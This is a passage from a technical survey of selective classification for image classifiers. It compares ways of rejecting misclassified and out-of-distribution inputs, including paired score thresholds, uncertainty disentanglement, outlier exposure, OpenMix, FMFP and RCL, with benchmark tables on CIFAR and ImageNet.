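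Every experiment used softmax confidence as the confidence score. The second score was one of twelve published novelty scores, four versions of SIRC or two versions of the plug-in rule. The table gives DS-AURC for some of these pairs, and lower is better. ReAct caps unusually large features before it computes Energy. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an input's features to the average features of each class, and the Gram score is based on whether correlations between features stay within the range found in training.

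| Second score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Energy | 0.198 | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| ReAct | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| ViM | 0.198 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.082 |
| Gram | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.097 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

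Li and colleagues conclude that two scores consistently outperform one, but their largest gains are over a weak novelty score used alone. On the near ImageNet sets, GradNorm alone has an AURC of 0.532. Pairing it with softmax confidence lowers the AURC to 0.241, the same as softmax confidence alone.

Adding the best second score to softmax confidence lowers the area by 3% on the near CIFAR-100 sets and 15% on the far ones, and by 6% and 21% on the near and far ImageNet sets. DS-F1 changes less. The best pair raises it from 67.4% to 67.7% on the near CIFAR-100 sets and from 57.0% to 59.2% on the far ones, and no pair adds more than 0.6 points on ImageNet. These results support the paper's finding that a second score helps mainly with far inputs.

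The finding may not hold for stronger networks. On DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a larger transformer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, ReAct lowered the area by 13% on the near sets and 18% on the far ones. It raised DS-F1 by 1.4 points on the near sets and 0.9 points on the far ones. Better features may make near inputs easier to recognise, though the evidence comes from a single network.

A designer would also have to know which second score to pick. The Gram score worked best on the far CIFAR-100 sets but was almost useless on ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis score worked best.

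The far CIFAR-100 sets have a much larger area than the near ones, although far inputs should be easier to reject and, as Li and colleagues point out, most methods were designed for them. The mixture is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the inputs. Softmax confidence separates novel from familiar images about equally well in both cases, with AUROCs of 80.8% (near) and 79.3% (far), but the far sets, which include SVHN, are larger, so novel images make up more of the mixture.

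Li and colleagues also exchanged the roles of the two scores. With ViM as the novelty signal and softmax confidence as the confidence score, DS-F1 on the near CIFAR-100 sets was 67.5%. With the roles reversed, it was 47.3%, and they infer that ViM is a poor confidence score. But the system accepts an input only if both scores pass, so exchanging them should change nothing. Softmax confidence alone reached 67.4%, and their own proof rules out the pair doing worse than that. A search over too narrow a range of thresholds could produce the lower figure. The experiment therefore cannot show that ViM is a poor confidence score, although Xia and Bouganis's tests on misclassified images suggest that it may be.

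### Cross-entropy and CutMix

A joint measure is most useful when two networks have opposite strengths. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. One used the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. The novel images came from MNIST. They scored novelty with KL matching, which compares a network's output probabilities with the typical output for each class.

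CutMix separated the digits from the familiar images better than cross-entropy did and had slightly higher accuracy, 77.8% against 77.3%. But its softmax confidence was worse at ranking errors on familiar images, with an AURC of 0.069 against 0.062. Cross-entropy also had the higher maximum DS-F1, 56.5% against 53.9%, according to the project page of Li and colleagues.

This result depends on the score used to detect novelty. Over all four far sets, with nearest neighbours as the second score, CutMix had a DS-F1 of 59.8% and cross-entropy 58.3%. CutMix also had the better area, 0.312 against 0.335. On the near sets, cross-entropy did better with all nine settings tested for the second score. DS-F1 therefore ranks combinations of a network and two scores, so the better training method can change with the scores. Across CutMix runs, the AURC for familiar errors had a standard deviation of 0.007,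 as large as the gap between CutMix and cross-entropy.

### Thresholds from one novel set, tested on another

One experiment avoids the built-in advantage of two thresholds. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images to choose thresholds for softmax confidence and ReAct, then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST images. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

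| Rule | Validation | Test, thresholds from validation | Test, thresholds from test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen on the validation data, the pair beat ReAct alone by 1.1 points. The pair could have done worse than ReAct, so this result is evidence that the second threshold helped. But the pair scored 5.9 points lower than it would have with the best thresholds for the test data, a loss more than five times the gain from the second threshold. The best threshold for softmax confidence within the pair was 0.93 on the validation data and 0.37 on the test data.

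The low F1 values also imply that novel images outnumbered familiar ones by at least 3.7 to 1 in the test. Otherwise, with an accuracy of about 77%, a threshold low enough to accept every input would have given an F1 above 27.2%. Thresholds tuned to such a mixture would reject far too much in a system that rarely receives novel inputs. The experiment covers one network, one pair of scores and one pair of novel datasets, and it does not measure variation between runs.

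### Whether one number can do the job

Two thresholds can also be written as one number. The system subtracts each threshold from the corresponding score, takes the smaller difference and accepts the input if the result is at least zero. The choice is therefore how to combine the two signals into that number. The weighted sum from the theory section accepts a half-plane of r and g values, while separate thresholds accept a rectangle.

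The same half-plane is optimal under DS-F1. Let F be the highest F1 that any rule can reach. Accepting one more input raises 2 · (accepted correct predictions) by twice the input's chance of being familiar and correctly labelled, and it raises the denominator by one. The optimal rule accepts the input if twice that chance exceeds F. Since the chance is (1 − r) / (1 + g · π/(1 − π)), the condition becomes

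r(x) + (F/2) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) < 1 − F/2,

which is again a weighted sum and one threshold. A similar argument for DS-AURC gives a weighted sum at each level of coverage. By both of the paper's measures, then, one number built from the true r(x) and g(x) does at least as well as any pair of thresholds on them.

Three photographs show how separate thresholds on r and g, which accept a rectangular region, can fail. With the costs used in the theory section, the optimal system accepts inputs for which r + 0.6 · g is at most 0.4. A rabbit seen from behind (r = 0.30, g = 0.05) has a sum of 0.33 and a dog of a rare breed (r = 0.02, g = 0.50) has a sum of 0.32, so the system should accept both. The small dog in a costume (r = 0.25, g = 0.30) has a sum of 0.43, so the system should reject it. But separate thresholds that accept the first two must allow r up to at least 0.30 and g up to at least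 0.50, so they also accept the dog in a costume.

Designers put thresholds on a novelty signal such as the feature norm, not on g(x), so how much a rectangle loses in practice depends on that signal. Suppose again that the norms of familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 20 and standard deviation 2. The norms of novel inputs have the same spread, with mean 12 for far inputs and 18 for near ones. The table gives the highest error probability r at which the optimal rule still accepts an input.

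| Feature norm | 16 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far novel inputs | reject | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Near novel inputs | reject | reject | reject | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

For far inputs, the limit jumps from rejection to almost its full value between norms of 16 and 18, so thresholds of about 17 on the norm and 0.4 on r come close to the optimum. For near inputs, the limit rises gradually, and no pair of thresholds approximates it well. This may contribute to the weak results on near inputs, but the main problem is the overlap in the signal itself, which constrains every way of combining it with confidence.

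On the near ImageNet sets, SIRC, which combines softmax confidence and the feature norm into a single score, had an AURC of 0.245, while softmax confidence paired with nearest neighbours, using two thresholds, reached 0.229. The two systems used different novelty signals, and only the pair could adapt its thresholds to the test set at each level of coverage. These experiments do not compare two thresholds with a weighted sum of the same two scores.

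In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues tested weighted sums, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data. The system had to accept at least 80% of familiar images and at most 21% of novel ones. The error rate among accepted familiar images was 0.676% with softmax confidence, 0.665% with nearest neighbours and 0.652% with their weighted sum. Adding ViM to softmax confidence brought no improvement. In their measure, too, the weight is chosen on the same examples that are used for scoring, and each single score is a special case of the sum, so the sum had an advantage by construction. In their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues plot results on ImageNet for a straight-line boundary, SIRC and single scores, but not for a rectangle.

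A fair test would give both rules the same two scores. Each rule has two settings, either two thresholds or a weight and a threshold, and the tester would choose them on validation data whose novel classes do not occur in the test data. For DS-AURC, the tester would also have to fix one pair of thresholds for each level of coverage before seeing the test labels. The tester would repeat this over many combinations of validation and test sets, with several training runs and a stated share of novel inputs. The results would show whether the two-threshold rule's simpler, rectangular shape makes up for its theoretical loss when the estimates of r(x) and g(x) are poor.

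## Experiments that separate two kinds of uncertainty

A combined rule needs two scores, and some researchers look for them in the sources of a network's uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a photo of a dog from behind, and more training photos do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data, so it shrinks as the training set grows. For example, a network trained on photos of only three puppies of a rare breed may give an uncertain prediction for a fourth that any vet could label.

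The two kinds of uncertainty correspond only partly to the two failures, with ambiguity matching misclassified inputs and ignorance matching novel ones. Current methods also have trouble telling ambiguity from ignorance.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual method compares the outputs of several networks, which come either from separate training runs (an ensemble) or from random changes to one trained network. It uses entropy, −Σ p_i · log(p_i), which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The split is

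entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

The first term on the right, called expected entropy, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the networks' predictions differ. The table shows invented probabilities for dog, cat and rabbit from two networks.

| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
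|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ambiguous dog | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Puppy of a rare breed | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.99, 0 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Plush toy dog | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The ambiguous dog and the car have the same average prediction, so only separating the two kinds of uncertainty can distinguish them. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast between an ensemble whose members all make uncertain predictions and one whose members confidently predict different answers. The separation doesn't help with the plush toy, because both networks confidently predict that it is a dog.

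### Where the match with r(x) and g(x) breaks down

The error probability r(x) contains both kinds of uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) splits a classifier's expected loss on a familiar input into the loss of the best possible classifier and the regret, the excess caused by imperfect learning. Suppose 90% of photos like the puppy's show a dog and 10% show a cat, and the classifier labels the photo "cat". Then r(x) is 0.9, of which 0.1 is ambiguity and 0.8 is regret, so a score for ambiguity alone would miss most of the risk.

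The density ratio g(x) depends on which novel inputs occur. If foxes replace cars as the usual novel input, g(x) changes for many photos, but each photo's mutual information stays the same because it depends only on the networks and their training data.

Aleatoric uncertainty also has no clear meaning for a novel input. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the probability of a label given x is p(x, y)/p(x), which is undefined where familiar inputs never occur. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) concludes that aleatoric estimates for novel inputs can be arbitrary, and adds that networks do not automatically disagree on these inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2022) found experimentally, in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on out-of-distribution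 data.

Another problem is that entropy cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10, when there are three classes. If every network gives each pet a probability of one third, expected entropy is 1.10 and mutual information is zero. A car that left all the networks undecided in this way would therefore count as purely ambiguous. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) describe this limit in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* and credit it to Wimmer and colleagues.

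### Does a system that rejects need the separation?

One reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to let a designer weight them by how harmful each kind of error is or how common novel inputs are. A system could score each photo by its expected entropy plus w times its mutual information. The entropy of the average prediction is this score with w fixed at 1, which ties the ambiguous dog and the car at 0.69. If novel inputs become rare and the designer lowers w to 0.2, the car's score falls to 0.18 while the dog's stays at 0.69.

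The two uncertainties can also call for different actions after a rejection. In an example from De Jong and colleagues, a person may be able to name an unfamiliar object in plain view, but an object hidden from the camera needs a new picture. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a similar distinction to facial expression classification, deferring ambiguous faces and rejecting novel inputs. A single threshold would not separate these two groups.

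Xia and Bouganis argue that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter when misclassified and novel inputs should both be rejected. In the table, a limit of 0.3 on the entropy of the average rejects the ambiguous dog, the puppy and the car without distinguishing the reasons for rejection. The argument is sound if the only choice is to accept or reject and the built-in weight suits the user, but it does not cover cases where different reasons call for different follow-up actions.

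For familiar inputs, a theorem by Paplhám and colleagues supports the case for mixing. They consider a user who limits both the error rate and the regret among accepted inputs. The best score is then

(1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · regret, with λ between ½ and 1.

If only wrong labels matter, λ is ½ and the score ranks inputs by the sum of the two kinds of uncertainty, which is r(x). Separating them, even perfectly, would therefore not improve the rejection of misclassified inputs. It would help a user who cares about regret in itself, for instance because a better classifier is available for the rejected inputs.

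Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds deliberately ambiguous digits to ordinary handwritten ones, and used pictures of clothing as novel inputs. The entropy of a single network's output could not separate the clothing from the familiar digits. But the network would misclassify many of the ambiguous digits, so a system meant to reject both misclassified and novel inputs should reject those too.

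Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty did clearly hurt active learning, where the system selects which images a person should label next. With 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one in the pool, a network trained on images selected by softmax entropy never got above about 50% accuracy. A network trained on images selected by a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty reached 70% with 240 labelled images. The reason for the uncertainty matters in this task because a network learns little from a labelled ambiguous digit.

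### Expected entropy against mutual information

If the split worked as intended, expected entropy would be the better score for misclassified familiar inputs, and mutual information would be better for novel ones. Jaeger and colleagues tested this in their FD-Shifts benchmark. They ran each image through a network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout, and calculated all the scores from the same 50 outputs. The table gives AURC × 1000 for their convolutional networks, where lower is better. iWildCam contains photos from wildlife cameras, and its novel inputs come from classes held back from training.

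| Familiar data | Novel data | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 72.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 5.43 | 5.49 | 5.71 | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 540 | 544 | 535 | 546 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 306 | 308 | 302 | 318 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 434 | 429 | 453 | 438 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 224 | 223 | 227 | 226 |
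| iWildCam | held-back classes | 175 | 175 | 218 | 180 |

Expected entropy was better on familiar CIFAR-100 images, as the theory predicts. On novel inputs, mutual information was slightly better when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set but clearly worse with CIFAR-10 and iWildCam. The benchmark has eleven tests with new classes, each run on a convolutional network and a transformer. Expected entropy had the lower AURC in 18 of these 22 comparisons, mutual information had the lower AURC in two, and the other two were ties. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be distinguished by their expected benefits.

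Two features of the test may have worked against mutual information. When testing on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the misclassified familiar images, which include many of the ambiguous ones that would be hard to tell from novel inputs by expected entropy. Dropout also samples all its networks from a single training run, so their predictions may differ less than those of independently trained networks.

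Mukhoti and colleagues used ensembles of separately trained networks. The table gives their AUROCs for novelty detection, in per cent. The familiar data are CIFAR-10 in the first three columns and ImageNet in the last. The novel images in the last column come from ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
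| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 55.5 |
| Feature density, one network | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 59.4 |

Mutual information did better than the entropy of the average on two sets and worse on the other two. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that curated datasets contain few ambiguous images, so the entropy of the average reflects mostly epistemic uncertainty and splitting it helps little. The advantage of mutual information on ImageNet fits this explanation, since many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes.

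The result may also depend on which measure of disagreement a test uses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared epistemic measures built from different loss functions, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Mutual information detected novel images best. A measure built from the right-or-wrong loss did worse because it is zero whenever the networks agree on the label, even if their probabilities differ widely.

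### Feature density for novelty, softmax entropy for ambiguity

The last row of the table shows Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which gets its two estimates from different parts of one network. During training, DDU limits how far each layer can stretch distances. This limit and the network's shortcut connections help keep different inputs apart in the feature space. After training, DDU fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the training features. A low density at a new input's features indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, softmax entropy indicates whether the input is ambiguous.

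Mukhoti and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the two estimates separate. First, a single mixture of class distributions generally cannot provide both the best density and the best class probabilities. Second, the softmax entropy of one network is unreliable for novel inputs. They prove that if an ensemble gives two inputs similar total entropy but one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one network must give that input lower entropy than the other. In the pet example, each network alone gives the car an entropy of 0.06, below even the clear dog's 0.10.

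DDU matched or beat the ensembles on most of these sets with the compute of a single network. But feature density did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so it cannot replace softmax entropy. How well it detects novel inputs also depends on the architecture. With VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections, its AUROC on ImageNet-O was 51.7%, close to chance. Density also estimates only p_in, so it ranks inputs in the same order as g(x) only if novel inputs have a suitable distribution, such as a uniform one over the feature space.

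These AUROCs measure only novelty detection, not how well one rule rejects both misclassified and novel inputs. DDU's rule is to distrust predictions at low density, but it doesn't specify a weight for adding density to entropy. The software library *probly* (2026) implements DDU without a total score, so its selective prediction for DDU uses softmax entropy alone.

### Correlated estimates

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 uncertainty methods, twelve of which provide the distribution over predictions needed to split entropy into expected entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two scores was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Changing the relative weights of two scores has little effect when they rank inputs in almost the same order.

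Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks have seen fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis score, the correlation was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, which is an advantage in a score meant only to detect novelty.

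However, their test of epistemic uncertainty provides little evidence about novel inputs, because it used shifted ones, namely ImageNet photos with blur, noise and other corruptions. The Mahalanobis score did best after tuning on the same corruptions at the same strength, but lost its advantage at the next strength. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 67.5%.

De Jong and colleagues dispute that correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates shows a failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If the ambiguous inputs are also the ones a network knows least about, accurate estimates have to be correlated. De Jong and colleagues propose changing one cause of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling some of the training labels should raise only the aleatoric one. They use the resulting loss of accuracy to measure how much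 uncertainty each change adds.

For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information passed the test but expected entropy failed. Mutual information had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost through smaller training sets, and of only about 0.02 in absolute value with the accuracy lost through shuffled labels. Expected entropy followed label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with the effect of less data was also high, at about 0.95 in absolute value.

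It did much worse when the networks started from pretrained weights. When networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the cause it should have ignored. This may explain part of the disagreement, since Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet. The test also uses averages over a whole dataset, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages do not guarantee a correct split for a single photo.

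Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can help separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones even when both respond to ambiguity. In the study of facial expressions, the correlation with annotators' disagreement was 0.66 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 for the epistemic one, so both responded to ambiguous faces. Ambiguous faces and novel inputs still formed separate groups on a plot of the two estimates.

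### Does epistemic uncertainty indicate novelty at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, whereas novelty detection is about whether the input comes from another distribution. They compared ImageNet photos that fit several labels with photos from outside the ImageNet classes, and scores based on the network's output separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Such poor separation is a serious failure for novelty detection but matters less in the combined problem.

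Their argument about epistemic uncertainty applies to both problems. With unlimited familiar data, the network's parameters would be certain, so every sampled network would give the same output. Mutual information would then be zero for all photos, including those of novel animals such as foxes. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, sampling different versions of its final layer. As the training set grew, the versions converged and novelty detection got worse, until it was close to that of an ordinary single network.

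The argument assumes that familiar data determine the parameters completely. This is plausible for a single linear layer, as in the experiment. Large networks with different parameters can give the same output for every familiar photo but different outputs for a photo of a fox, though it is less certain that they do so in practice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow.

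This argument doesn't apply to feature density, which doesn't depend on disagreement, but feature density can fail when the features of novel inputs overlap with those of a training class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the novel inputs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

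### What a perfect separation would provide

All these experiments test estimators, so a high correlation or a poor AURC shows only that a particular method fails to separate the two uncertainties. Accurate estimates could still be useful. Even a method that separates the two uncertainties cleanly might still reject the wrong inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues come closest to working with true values of ambiguity and regret. They used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, such as CIFAR-10H, and treated the share of labels each class received as its true probability. This let them calculate both quantities directly and compare 14 methods against them. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified regret, and this ranking differed greatly from the ranking by novelty detection. Some methods were near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Each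 ranking was stable when they retrained the networks, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

An estimator can therefore be good at finding a network's avoidable errors but poor at finding novel inputs. In the combined problem, adding exact values of ambiguity and regret would give r(x), but g(x) would still be unknown. Repeated human labels can provide ambiguity and regret for familiar photos, but they contain no information about how often cars or foxes will appear once the classifier is in use.

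## Experiments that change how the classifier is trained

SIRC, the plug-in rule and paired thresholds all leave the network unchanged. Retraining the network can improve the features that every score depends on, but the results are harder to interpret because the retrained network misclassifies different inputs.

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested RegMixup, which adds blends of two training photos with blended labels, on CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet110. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.1%, and the AURC for misclassified images improved from 9.5 to 7.9 (all AURCs in this section are multiplied by 1,000). But the AUROC for misclassified against correct images fell from 90.1% to 89.4%. These figures don't show whether the ranking became worse or the network corrected the errors that were easiest to spot and kept the harder ones.

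### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2019. The network trains on its usual photos and also on outliers, images that belong to none of its classes, and learns to be undecided about them. The survey *Open-world machine learning* (2024) gives the loss as

loss = average of −log(p_y) over familiar images + λ · average of −(1/K) · Σ log(p_i) over outliers,

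where p_y is the probability of the correct label. The second average is lowest when all K classes have the same probability. For the car with probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, its value is 2.22, and at one third each it would be 1.10.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained with λ = 0.5 and 300,000 random images that contained none of the CIFAR classes. The novel test images come from other datasets, so the network has to generalise from the outliers it saw in training. The table compares ordinary training with outlier exposure, using softmax confidence as the score. Novelty AUROCs are averages over six novel sets.

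| Familiar data and network | Novelty AUROC | Misclassification AUROC | Misclassification AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 89.9 → 98.0 | 90.1 → 90.0 | 9.5 → 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.3 → 98.6 | 93.1 → 93.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 91.6 → 98.2 | 93.1 → 91.4 | 5.7 → 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.2 → 86.3 | 84.9 → 83.8 | 89.1 → 103.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 78.0 → 90.1 | 88.5 → 86.4 | 46.8 → 58.1 |
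| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.8 → 88.5 | 86.2 → 84.3 | 66.1 → 87.0 |

The harm in the reported trade-off is consistent on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 only DenseNet shows a clear loss of AUROC. The comparison omits the accuracy of the networks trained with outliers, so lower accuracy may explain part of the rise in AURC.

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure improves the detection of novel inputs by about 12 points and worsens misclassification detection by one or two. A system that often receives novel inputs could therefore do better on the combined problem with outlier exposure.

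Cen and colleagues compared outlier exposure with pre-training, in which the network first learns from another, larger dataset. Both helped separate novel inputs from correctly classified ones, but only pre-training also helped with misclassified inputs. They also proposed a test in which the system receives one or five examples of each novel class, which give it some information about the novel distribution.

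### Two proposed mechanisms

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues attribute the harm to compressed features. They measure compression by dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class centres, and outlier exposure lowered this ratio. Tight, widely spaced classes leave room between them for novel images. But a dog that the network mistakes for a cat lands inside the cat cluster, and a tighter cluster makes that dog harder to distinguish from real cats. Outlier exposure also lowered the confidence of correct predictions, bringing it closer to that of wrong predictions.

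The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. No experiment changed the ratio while keeping everything else the same. Zhu and colleagues also argue that features can be too spread out or too compact, and that the best range differs between the two tasks. Without a way to find that range in advance, the theory can fit almost any result.

In their 2024 paper *RCL*, much of the same group instead points to the order of average confidences. On CIFAR-100, networks with ordinary training were most confident on correct predictions, less confident on novel images and least confident on misclassified ones. With outlier exposure, they were least confident on novel images. Zhu and colleagues infer that the two training aims conflict.

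But a rule that rejects both misclassified and novel inputs doesn't need to rank one below the other. Ranking novel images below misclassified ones raises only the AUROC for novelty detection, so part of the reported trade-off may come from how novelty detection is scored.

### Flat minima

Zhu, Cheng and two co-authors proposed FMFP in 2022. It has no training term for outliers or errors. They had noticed that a network's confidence can become less reliable late in training while its accuracy is still rising, so FMFP looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights at which small changes barely raise the loss.

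According to Li and colleagues, FMFP combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then trains the network to have a low loss at that point. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several stages of training.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, Zhu and colleagues found that FMFP raised the misclassification AUROC from 90.4% to 94.0% and the novelty AUROC from 89.9% to 94.1%. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.3% to 94.4%, so the gain probably doesn't come from the network making fewer mistakes. FMFP also improved both AUROCs with WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, it raised the misclassification AUROC by 2.1 points but lowered the novelty AUROC by 0.4 points.

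These results already count against an unavoidable trade-off. One change to the optimisation helped with both failures in three of the four settings.

### OpenMix

OpenMix uses outliers to improve misclassification detection. Training works as follows:

1. Add a "reject" class to the list, so that the pet classifier has dog, cat, rabbit and reject.
2. Blend a familiar photo with an outlier, pixel by pixel. The familiar photo's share is random but usually close to one half.
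3. Give the blend a label in the same proportions. An even blend of a dog and a landscape is half "dog" and half "reject".
4. Train on the ordinary photos and the blends together.

After training, the system takes its label and confidence only from the original classes. The blends are meant to fill the regions around each class where ordinary training provides few examples and networks tend to be overconfident.

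Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately. These are the results for ResNet110.

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: misclassification AUROC | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: misclassification AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 | 90.1 | 73.3 | 84.9 |
| Reject class, unblended outliers | 94.0 | 91.2 | 71.4 | 85.5 |
| Blends, remaining label share spread over all classes | 93.8 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 |
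| Blends and reject class (OpenMix) | 95.0 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The last two rows both use blended outliers and differ only in how they label them. One spreads the outlier's share of the label evenly over the known classes, as outlier exposure does, and the other assigns it to the reject class. Switching to the reject class raised the AUROC by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Whether outliers do harm therefore depends on what the network has to learn about them.

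On CIFAR-100, OpenMix's accuracy and AUROC imply an AUGRC of 0.055 by the formula in the section on measurement, compared with 0.065 for ordinary training. More than four fifths of this improvement comes from OpenMix's higher accuracy.

OpenMix also made softmax confidence better at detecting novel inputs, but by much less than outlier exposure did. On CIFAR-100, it raised the novelty AUROC by 1.7 points with ResNet110, 4.4 with DenseNet and 6.9 with WideResNet, while outlier exposure raised it by about 12 on each network. The trade-off is therefore smaller but still present, because the best method for novel inputs is still not the best for wrong labels. OpenMix was also tested on the two failures separately, so there is no combined score.

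### RCL: one aim after the other

*RCL* tests whether one network can learn to reject both misclassified and novel inputs. For misclassified inputs, it uses either FMFP or the correctness ranking loss (CRL), which compares how often the network has labelled two training photos correctly so far. If the network has been right about one photo 90% of the time and the other 50%, the loss is zero once its confidence on the first is at least 0.4 higher. For novel inputs, it uses LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training. This prevents the network from reducing its loss just by making all logits larger, which inflates confidence.

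RCL trains in three steps:

1. Train a network with CRL or FMFP, or take one that already detects misclassified inputs well.
2. Train it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with LogitNorm. A penalty discourages changes to the weights, and it is heaviest for those to which the network's predictions are most sensitive.
3. Average the weights from the start of this second stage and from the end of each epoch.

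The table gives AUROCs for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues state that the combined test has equal numbers of misclassified and novel images.

| Training | Misclassification | Novelty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| LogitNorm | 79.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| CRL | 86.9 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| FMFP | 86.9 | 72.9 | 84.2 |
| CRL and LogitNorm at once | 86.0 | 74.0 | – |
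| FMFP and LogitNorm at once | 73.2 | 84.1 | – |
| RCL, starting from CRL | 86.1 | 81.0 | 87.7 |
| RCL, starting from FMFP | 87.1 | 79.1 | 86.8 |

In the combined test, methods that target only one kind of failure are hardly better than ordinary training, while RCL gains three to four points. The networks in that column differ in accuracy by less than three points, and the CRL version of RCL is only one point more accurate than ordinary training.

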